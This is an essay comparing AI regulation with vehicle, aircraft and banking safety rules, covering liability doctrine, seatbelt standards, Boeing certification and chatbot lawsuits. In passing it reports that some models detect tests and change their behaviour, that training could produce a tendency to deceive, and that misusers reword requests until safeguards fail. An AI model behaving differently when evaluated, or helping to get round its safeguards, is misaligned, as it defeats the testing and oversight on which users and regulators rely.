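# Comparing AI regulation with bank, aircraft and vehicle safety rules

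## The argument for regulating makers as well as users

Laws on road traffic, aviation and banking bind the companies that supply a product as well as the people who use it. Police can fine a driver for speeding, and other laws require the carmaker to fit seatbelts. An airline is responsible for how its crews fly, but an aviation authority must approve an aircraft's design, by issuing a type certificate, before the aircraft can enter service. A borrower who lies on a loan application commits fraud, and the bank must meet a capital requirement, which means that a minimum share of its funding has to come from its owners, who lose their money first. Many people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) cite this pattern to argue that the law should bind developers, the companies that train AI models, as well as the people and organisations that use them.

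In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, named cars, aircraft and drugs as the best analogy for AI, "at least at the current stage of the exponential", and called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The research organisation GovAI had earlier complained, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, that constructing an apartment building gets more public oversight than developing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) cites thalidomide, the drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, and the gains in air safety that followed stricter rules. The paper concedes that drugs and aircraft do physical harm while AI's harms are "systemic", but argues that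 the same reason for regulating applies, which is to prevent irreparable consequences before they spread.

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. In the older industry, penalties for careless or dishonest users left too much harm in place.
2. Rules on makers reduced that harm at a cost worth paying.
3. Three facts justified those rules: makers could prevent the harm more cheaply than users, makers knew more than buyers or officials, and strangers to the sale bore part of the loss.
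4. AI resembles the older industry in those respects.

If all four premises hold, the law should bind developers as well as users. The argument doesn't determine what developers' duties should be, so someone can accept it and still doubt that an AI regulator should copy the FAA.

### Why the law puts duties on makers

Most of the argument for regulating makers appears in Justice Roger Traynor's concurring opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it deeply. The California Supreme Court upheld her award because the jury could infer that the bottler had been negligent. Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a broader rule. He wrote that responsibility should lie "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health", which usually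 meant with the manufacturer, whether or not it had been negligent.

One reason to regulate makers is that they can often prevent harm more cheaply than users can. An engineer from the glass company testified that it tested about one bottle in 600 by holding it for a minute at 450 pounds per square inch, when the normal pressure inside was under 50. The company could do this for pennies a bottle, while a waitress could not do it at all. But sometimes the user can prevent harm more cheaply. For example, a driver can replace a worn tyre for far less than a manufacturer would spend designing one that never wears out.

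Another reason to regulate makers is that they know more about their products than users do. Buyers can't see a flaw inside a bottle's glass, so they will take the cheaper brand, and the careful manufacturer gains no sales from its care. Traynor attributed this to mass production, writing in a passage quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare that manufacturing processes had become either inaccessible to the public or "beyond the ken of the general public". Officials can know little more than customers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in expertise between frontier developers and everyone else, including regulators, courts, possible victims and even academic specialists in machine learning.

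Harm to strangers matters even when buyers know what they are getting. A motorist might knowingly choose a cheap car with weak brakes because part of the harm from a crash would fall on a pedestrian who had no say in the purchase. Similarly, when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, patients suffer even though they never dealt with the criminal or the developer.

This reasoning fits AI well in some cases and badly in others. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a tendency to deceive people would arise in training, and that users could do little to detect or correct it. The developer is plainly better placed to deal with that risk. But when an employer lets a model reject job applicants without checking its reasons, the employer has created the risk and can remove it most easily.

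### Rules before harm and rules after it

Traynor was writing about liability, where the injured person sues after the harm and the maker pays. Prosecution also comes afterwards, when the state punishes an offence. Other rules apply before anyone is hurt. A standard specifies what every product must contain or withstand. An approval requirement forbids sale or operation until an authority agrees. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials, such as bank supervisors, who can demand non-public information and use judgement in acting on it.

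The case for placing duties on makers does not settle which kind of duty to choose. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: how much the authority knows compared with private parties, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and administrative costs. If a company understands its risks much better than officials do, officials may write the wrong standard, while a company that expects to pay damages has reason to use what it knows. The gap in expertise that Ramakrishnan describes is therefore a reason to make developers responsible, but also a reason not to let a regulator dictate the details.

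Liability is a weaker deterrent for a company that expects to escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt before paying. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that either liability or regulation can be better than the other, and that using both is generally better than using one alone.

Ramakrishnan thinks the weakness is severe for frontier AI. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns, and a developer already facing a ruinous judgment might take on even riskier projects in the hope of earning enough to survive. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from investigating its own models, because its findings may help a plaintiff. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and must give government officials or independent private experts the power to check that they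 do. On the other side, a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that an approval system depends on regulators being able to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is hard while experts dispute the risks themselves. Liability doesn't require experts to agree beforehand. This is a strong objection to approval, but a weaker one to a duty to run tests and disclose the results, because officials can impose that duty before deciding how much risk to allow.

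### General-purpose models and their supply chain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, most of which developers do not specify in advance. A narrow model learns from data about one field. It may drive a car or diagnose disease but, as Ramakrishnan notes, not both. The developer of a general-purpose model first trains it on an immense body of data that includes much of the text on the internet. The developer then extends the model's abilities, for example by training it further on material from a particular field, which is called fine-tuning.

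Several companies may stand between that developer and the person who relies on the output. A Lawfare article on tort law lists fine-tuners, providers of tools for AI agents, internet intermediaries, cloud companies and chip manufacturers among them. For example, one firm might fine-tune a model for legal work, a second might connect it to email and document stores, and a solicitor might then use it to draft a contract. A mistake in the contract might come from the original model, the fine-tuning, the connection to the documents or the solicitor's instructions.

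Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or alter an open-weight model without asking the developer. *Regulating AI Hypothetically and in Reality*, from the American Enterprise Institute, argues from facts like these that AI no longer fits the simple pattern of making and selling goods. It says developers control neither all their inputs nor all later uses, so holding them to account for those uses is futile. That conclusion goes too far, because the law requires carmakers to fit seatbelts even though they do not control drivers. Premise 3 requires only that the maker can prevent some harms more cheaply than anyone further down the chain, though those harms are harder to identify when control is dispersed.

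### Regulating uses, models or companies

Lawmakers also have to decide what triggers a rule. A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI in a certain way, a model-based rule when the model has a certain property, and an entity-based rule when the company that develops the model has a certain property. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the choice with two state bills that did not become law and with sample wording of their own.

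| Type | Example for AI | What triggers the rule | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based | Texas HB 1709 (2025) | AI decisions affecting access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services | Speed limit |
| Model-based | California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations in training | Type certificate |
| Entity-based | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | More than $1 billion a year spent on developing advanced, broadly capable AI | Bank supervision |

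These labels describe what triggers a rule, which need not determine who must comply. The Texas bill, for example, would have required risk plans from developers and distributors as well as from businesses using AI. A use-based rule can also address harm before it happens, as the bill's risk plans were meant to do. The dispute over makers and users therefore overlaps with the dispute over triggers but is not the same.

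The California bill set a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold was 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary steps of arithmetic. No research had found that models become dangerous at that point. Most supporters of the bill treated the figure as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4, and a later amendment added a second condition, that the computation cost at least $100 million. A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, when there is no finished model to test, but critics object that training computation is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

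### How to test an analogy

The choice of comparison can decide how people think AI should be regulated before they have examined AI itself. In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a black box, electricity and nuclear weapons, and traced how such comparisons influence policy. For instance, if US courts liken a chatbot to a search engine, its developer may get some of the protection that websites have against lawsuits over other people's content, but if they treat the chatbot as creating its own content, the developer may be liable for what it writes.

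Comparisons with older technologies lead to equally varied conclusions. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a George Washington University working paper, draws on commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. An official who begins with flight will probably think of certification. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the investment firm a16z begins with the internet and observes that lawmakers regulated browsers and websites but put no burdens on the underlying protocols.

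Anyone who proposes applying one industry's rule to another is predicting that the rule will work there, and that prediction can be wrong. Maas writes that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which is fair for loose descriptions but too lenient for these proposals. They can be checked by finding the feature that made the rule work in the first industry and asking whether AI has it. Maas's own questions help with this, especially which features a comparison hides and what follows from hiding them.

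The glass company's engineers knew what made bottles burst and what the normal pressure was, so they could test at nine times that pressure. They could also treat one bottle as a fair sample of the hundreds made in the same way. Sampling is more reliable for AI, because copies of a model are identical until someone alters them. But the other conditions are harder to meet, since nobody can state the "normal pressure" on a product that people use for everything from homework to software engineering.

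When lawmakers skip this check, they risk what Maas calls governance misspecification, in which what a law names no longer matches its purpose. US export controls of the 1990s, for example, set thresholds for "high-performance computers" without allowing for improvements in computing. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a deeper mismatch, arguing that policies that treat AI as an instrument fail because AI systems also behave as actors, whose effects nobody can fully predict or trace to one person. Even Amodei expects the aircraft comparison to stop fitting, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons.

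General-purpose AI has five features that could make a rule borrowed from another industry ineffective. First, it has no fixed purpose. Regulators can crash a car at a chosen speed because they know it will travel on roads, but the same AI model may draft a letter and look for flaws in banking software. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), argued that a model's creator cannot rule out harmful use, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can.

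There is also no agreed measure of safety. There is more dispute over what an AI evaluation should measure than over an airworthiness standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Measurement is harder still because some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reported.

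AI changes so quickly that any fixed standard is hard to keep. Amodei notes that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, that they now write most of the software at the big AI companies, and that Congress can take several years to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

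People also misuse models deliberately. Those who want help with a crime will keep rewording their requests until a model's safeguards fail, whereas nothing in a crash test adapts to defeat the seatbelt. Banks face this problem with fraud and money laundering, but carmakers face it much less often.

Finally, a developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights or someone steals them. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports that misuse of open-weight models is harder both to prevent and to trace. An aviation authority can ground every aircraft of a faulty design, but no regulator has a comparable way to recall model files that others have already copied.

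## Seatbelts and vehicle design standards

Until the 1960s, American road safety policy was mostly about drivers. States licensed them, police fined them, and safety campaigns told them to take more care. This suited carmakers, because it left car design to them. By 1965 about 47,000 people a year were dying on US roads.

A few researchers began to ask why some people survived crashes that killed others. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash while training as a pilot, studied people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded in a 1942 paper that the body can withstand a great deal of force if something spreads it over enough distance and area. William Haddon, a physician at New York State's health department, turned this insight into a general method. He defined a crash injury as damage from energy that reaches the body faster than tissue can absorb it. His table,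 now known as the Haddon matrix, divides a crash into the time before, during and after impact, and lists what the people, the vehicle and the surroundings contribute at each stage. Alcohol, for example, is a human factor before the crash, and a steering column that impales the driver is a vehicle factor during it. Changing the steering column may still be the cheapest way to save a life, even when a drunk driver is wholly to blame for the collision.

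The lawyer Ralph Nader brought the argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which said that carmakers knew how to make crashes less deadly but spent the money on styling instead. Its first chapter argued that the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension made drivers lose control. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. In 1972, a federal study concluded that the early Corvair was no more prone to loss of control than similar cars of its time. This weakened Nader's most famous example, but his argument about injuries inside the car did not depend on it.

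President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and Haddon became the first head of the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its first standards took effect in January 1968. They required lap belts for every seat and, in most models, shoulder belts for the driver and front passenger. Engineers already understood seat belts by then, as Volvo had introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and American manufacturers had made front lap belts standard equipment by their 1964 models.

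### How a vehicle standard works

The 1966 act required standards to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective criteria. Many of the standards that followed set a result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The best-known example is Standard 208, on protecting people inside the car. In its main frontal test, a car carrying belted dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour. Readings from sensors in the dummies must stay within fixed limits. For a dummy the size of an average man, the chest may compress by no more than 63 millimetres and each thigh may bear no more than 10 kilonewtons.

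The limit for the head uses a formula called the head injury criterion:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [average of a between t₁ and t₂]^2.5 }

Here *a* is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the part of the crash, up to 15 milliseconds long, that gives the highest score. The score must not exceed 700. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by more than five, so a short, violent blow scores much higher than a longer, gentler one. Any competent laboratory can repeat the test and calculate the same score.

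American manufacturers certify on a label attached to each car that it meets every standard, and they don't need government approval to sell it. NHTSA then buys some cars from dealers and tests them. It also investigates defects that no standard covers, using complaints from owners and reports that manufacturers must file. If it finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, and since 1974 the manufacturer has had to offer the repair for free.

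This system depends heavily on what manufacturers disclose. Some GM engineers knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags, but GM did not begin its recall until 2014. NHTSA reviewed the crash reports in 2007 and decided not to open a formal investigation. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

European countries require manufacturers to get each vehicle type approved before sale. The manufacturer submits the type to a national authority, a designated laboratory carries out or witnesses the tests, and the authority then checks that the factory keeps building what it approved. This can catch a fault before anyone buys the car, but it has not made European cars clearly safer than American ones. Carol Flannagan and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, found that European models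 protected people better in frontal and side crashes, and American models in rollovers.

Prior approval also fails when a product behaves differently under test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. American emissions law, unlike American crash law, requires approval before sale, and both American and European regulators had approved the cars. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty with models that can detect a test, except that Volkswagen's engineers programmed the deception deliberately.

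### Liability for crashes that the driver caused

Courts extended manufacturers' duties at about the same time as Congress did. Erling Larsen was driving a Corvair in Michigan in 1964 when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism into his head. He sued GM, but did not claim that the car had caused the collision. GM replied that it only had to make cars fit for their intended purpose, which did not include collisions. Another federal appeals court had accepted that defence in 1966.

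In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the argument that manufacturers had no duty to design cars for collisions. The court reasoned that collisions were a frequent and foreseeable result of normal driving, so a manufacturer had to take reasonable care to avoid adding needlessly to the injuries, though it did not have to build a car that could survive every crash. Lawyers call this the crashworthiness doctrine. Under it, the manufacturer is liable only for the additional harm. If a driver would have broken an arm in any case but a badly designed steering column also fractured his skull, the manufacturer is liable for the skull fracture but not the broken arm.

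Larsen's case shows how manufacturers can be held liable for their designs without being held responsible for what users do wrong. A court can hold the driver liable for the collision and the manufacturer liable for the harm its design added. But the court can divide the harm this way only if someone can describe a safer design and estimate what would have happened with it.

### How many lives belts saved

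NHTSA estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by 45%. Researchers study crashes in which only one of the two people in front wore a belt, because careful drivers are more likely to buckle up and this would skew a simple comparison of belted and unbelted people. Both people went through the same impact, so its severity cannot explain why only one died. The NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) that belts saved about 330,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than all other vehicle safety technologies combined.

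Most of that benefit came late, after states began requiring people to wear their belts. In 1983, fifteen years after the first standards for carmakers, only about 14% of people wore them. Regulators had also tried to raise use through design, and many 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated the device so much that Congress banned any such requirement within the year. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts in 1984, other states followed, and use reached 49% in 1990 and about 90% by 2016. If wearers and non-wearers crashed equally often, a belt that prevents 45% of deaths among wearers would prevent about 6% of all deaths at 14% use and about 40% at 90% use.

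The economist Sam Peltzman objected to vehicle safety rules in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), arguing that people who feel safer drive faster and less carefully. He used data from 1947 to 1965 on income, alcohol consumption, speed and other influences on road deaths to predict how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without the new rules. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new safety devices. Peltzman found almost no difference between predicted and actual deaths, and some sign that pedestrians were dying in place of people inside cars.

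The behaviour he described is plausible, but drivers would have to change a great deal to offset the whole benefit of seatbelts. If a belt cuts a driver's risk of dying in a crash by 45%, the driver would have to crash about 82% more often to be in as much danger as before. Later studies found nothing close to that. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (Robert Crandall and John Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but much too little to cancel the benefit. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) used the different dates on which states adopted belt laws. It found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA claimed, and found no significant evidence of more careless driving.

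### Thirty years of argument over airbags

Because few people wore seatbelts, NHTSA proposed in 1969 to require "passive restraints", meaning airbags or belts that fastened themselves. The agency adopted a requirement, delayed it, suspended it, then reinstated it in 1977. It repealed the requirement in 1981 because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all their cars with automatic belts that owners could detach.

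Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court unanimously found the repeal arbitrary. The Court said that if the agency thought detachable belts would not work, it should have considered requiring airbags, and that it had given no reason for not doing so. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. NHTSA issued a new rule in 1984. Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991, and the requirement covered all new cars by the 1998 model year.

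The delay also affected injured people's right to sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because the federal standard at the time had deliberately let manufacturers choose among restraints. Such a standard can therefore protect a manufacturer from liability for omitting a safer option. Manufacturers and regulators argued over airbags for almost three decades, even though they could test them in a laboratory and count the deaths they were meant to prevent.

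### What would count as a seatbelt for AI

Advocates of AI regulation often compare developers to carmakers selling racing cars without seatbelts, and Amodei's models for regulation include cars, aircraft and drugs. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) argues that manufacturers should pay for the harm caused by careless and malicious users, since any product with enough users will have some of both. He gives the example of an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Telling pilots to concentrate did not help, but attaching a small rubber wheel to one lever did. Had carmakers paid for every crash, he writes, "seatbelts and airbags and anti-lock brakes would probably be invented and adopted faster".

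Developers already use several safeguards that might qualify. They train models to refuse dangerous requests (refusal training). They run filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Filters and refusal training are weak safeguards for open-weight models. Filters usually run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them, and users can remove refusal training. Some models have little refusal training to remove. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks.

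Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried leaving security material out of training when it built the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company had noticed that its models became better at hacking as their later training grew. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in later training. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, providing the source code and a short hint. To succeed, the model had to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

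| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |

Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro doubled the share of tasks it failed on Moonshot's own test, from 9.5% to 19%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). But this undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, probably because finding and exploiting a flaw takes the same skills as reading, writing and debugging code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A seatbelt, by contrast, protects people without making the car drive worse.

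Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By that standard, even a small reduction may be enough. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software. But nobody knows how many attacks a drop of 9.5 points prevents, whereas NHTSA can estimate how many deaths seatbelts prevent. And although a seatbelt protects the people in one car whatever other manufacturers do, the DeepSeek score shows that a criminal who finds Kimi too limited can download a more capable rival. A rule requiring developers to remove hacking ability would have to cover every comparable open-weight model to have much effect.

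### Chatbots as defective products

The United States has no safety standard for chatbots comparable to Standard 208, so injured people have turned to product liability. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes three usual claims: that the maker built a particular item badly, that the design was defective, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. To win any of these claims, plaintiffs must first persuade a court that the chatbot is a product, since courts have traditionally treated software as a service.

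The leading case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, dismissed only one claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because the app was built on its technology.

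The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between defects and expression illusory, since nobody can discuss a flaw in the app without discussing what the app says. He also warns that the ruling on Google could make any developer that licenses a model liable for what other companies build with it. The first objection is stronger for a chatbot's habit of agreeing with a suicidal user than for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. The second concerns the division of responsibility that makes general-purpose models hard to regulate, and no appeal court has resolved it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case.

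Other plaintiffs have followed Garcia. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. This argument helps them because a claim about customers' expectations may not require them to identify a better design. Plaintiffs have a harder task where the law does require one. National Law Review points out that no particular line of code produces a given answer, so an expert cannot identify the faulty part as easily as an engineer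 can identify a faulty steering column.

Plaintiffs can also win without proving that software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had refused to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Eight state attorneys general took another route in October 2026, suing OpenAI mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate count over how the company tested autonomous agents.

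The comparison with *Larsen* is harder to sustain for crimes against strangers. Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss their suits, arguing that a chatbot maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company also says it could not have known what he planned. In *Larsen*, collisions were foreseeable because of how often they happened across all cars, and GM did not need to predict any particular one. If courts apply the same reasoning to chatbots, OpenAI's ignorance of this gunman's plans will matter less than how often its models help violent people. But *Larsen* concerned accidents, and judges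 are often reluctant to blame a manufacturer for somebody else's deliberate crime. A bipartisan group of senators wants Congress to settle the question by holding both makers and users of advanced models liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Crash tests and people who want the safeguard to fail

A crash test is useful because one result predicts many others. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, explain this with Newton's second law, F = ma. A car that protects its occupants at 50 kilometres per hour should also protect them at lower speeds, because the deceleration, and therefore the force, will be smaller. They argue that no comparable theory connects an AI model's behaviour on test questions with its behaviour on new ones.

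One example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. Suppose every dangerous request in the official test happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A model could pass by learning to refuse whenever that word appears, then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without using it. The regulator would not know, because nobody can tell which rule a model has learned by reading its billions of numbers.

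This contrast is slightly overstated. Early airbags passed a test designed around an unbelted adult man at 30 miles per hour, but they inflated so forcefully that they killed people in much slower crashes. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to these airbags, and many of the victims were children. Regulators responded by adding tests with dummies the size of children and small women. A test can also be useful without a causal theory. A developer could measure how often its model gave dangerous medical advice in a random sample of real conversations, and the result would be a fair estimate of next month's rate if neither the model nor its users changed much.

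Random sampling does not work against someone who is looking for failures. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, an ordinary user will probably never see it fail, but someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting through, assuming each attempt is independent. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argues in economic terms that a design change that prevents carelessness saves millions of people the effort of constant attention, while one that prevents malice must defeat an intelligent opponent who can adapt after the maker has finished. Drivers in the 1970s did defeat seatbelts, by disconnecting buzzers or fastening the buckle behind them, but they mainly endangered themselves. The seatbelt comparison therefore fits cyberattacks less well than harms that users do not want, such as a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable teenager.

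AEI's sceptical *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) cites early laws that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each motor car. Officials had based the rule on the danger of runaway horses, and it removed the car's main benefit. This is a good reason to wait for evidence before setting a detailed standard, as American regulators did with seatbelts, but a poor argument for regulating only users, because the red-flag laws governed how people drove and placed no duty on manufacturers.

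An AI regulator could copy defect investigations more easily than crash tests. NHTSA could act on GM's defective ignition switches without first setting a standard for ignition switches. An AI regulator could likewise collect reports of serious incidents, investigate them and order a correction without first agreeing on a general measure of safety. Recalling an open-weight model would still be much harder than recalling a car, because a carmaker can write to the registered owners, but Moonshot has no register of who has copies of Kimi.

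## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

New aircraft designs need a regulator's approval, unlike new car designs in the United States. Amodei wants AI rules to resemble the aircraft regime. Flying has become far safer under that regime, but the regime has also failed badly. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 and grounded it two years later, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

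### From application to service

A manufacturer with a new airliner first briefs the FAA on the design, especially anything unusual, and applies for a type certificate. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of regulations the design must meet. Where those regulations do not cover a new technology, the FAA writes a special condition for that aircraft, as it did in 2007 for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries.

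The manufacturer next writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that the design meets each regulation, by calculation, laboratory tests, inspection, simulation or flight tests. For example, the wings must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and a full load of passengers must be able to get out within 90 seconds through half the exits. Inspectors check that whatever is tested matches the design drawings, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft to verify the manufacturer's data. Finally, the manufacturer certifies that the design complies, and the FAA issues the type certificate if its own findings agree.

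The type certificate covers only the design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a further phase, in which officials examine whether the factory can keep building the aircraft as approved. A manufacturer that passes receives a production certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the manufacturer can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft without proving the design again.

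Oversight continues once the aircraft is in service. Manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures and defects, and when the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, which legally obliges owners to correct it. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) counted 1,809 directives from 2013 to 2017, about one a day. The US Transportation Secretary had appointed the committee's five experts after the MAX crashes to review the FAA's aircraft certification process.

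The FAA also licenses the people and companies that use aircraft. An airline needs an operator certificate, and pilots, mechanics and dispatchers need licences. These approvals depend on one another. An aircraft designer may rely on pilots to handle a certain failure because the FAA requires them to train for it. The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot count on trained users, because the law does not require people to qualify before they use a chatbot.

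The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years and certifying a modified version of an existing type takes three to five. The economist Eli Dourado writes in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* that developing an airliner and getting it certified can cost billions of dollars, though manufacturers would have to spend much of that on design and prototypes anyway.

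Dourado also argues that strict rules can make flying less safe by discouraging manufacturers from adopting better technology. The FAA accepts this and applies lighter rules to small private aircraft. In most years, amateur-built aircraft, which need not meet any particular design standard, have been about twice as deadly per hour of flight as light-sport aircraft, which follow an industry standard. The FAA therefore relaxed its limits on light-sport aircraft in 2025, hoping to attract pilots who would otherwise fly amateur-built ones. Dourado does not want the same leniency for airliners, because they carry hundreds of millions of paying passengers a year and endanger more people on the ground.

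### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The FAA considers how each possible failure would affect an airliner and requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. The table gives the usual limits. Its last column applies them to an imaginary fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 15 million hours a year.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | How often the fleet would see it at that limit |
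|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 times a year |
| Major | Less control or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 150 times a year |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 3 times in two years |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | Once in 67 years |

The figure of one in a billion came from a rough calculation. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident from system faults per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each failure to one per billion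 flight hours.

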